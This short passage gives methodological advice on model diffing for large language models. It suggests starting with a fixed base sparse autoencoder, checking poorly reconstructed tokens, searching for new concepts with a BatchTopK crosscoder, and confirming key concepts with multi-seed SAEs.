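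For a large language model, it makes sense to start with the fixed base SAE and inspect the tokens whose activations it reconstructs badly. If these tokens suggest new concepts, a researcher can look for them using a BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling. It is then worthwhile to train separate SAEs on each version, with several seeds, to check the few concepts on which the conclusion depends.
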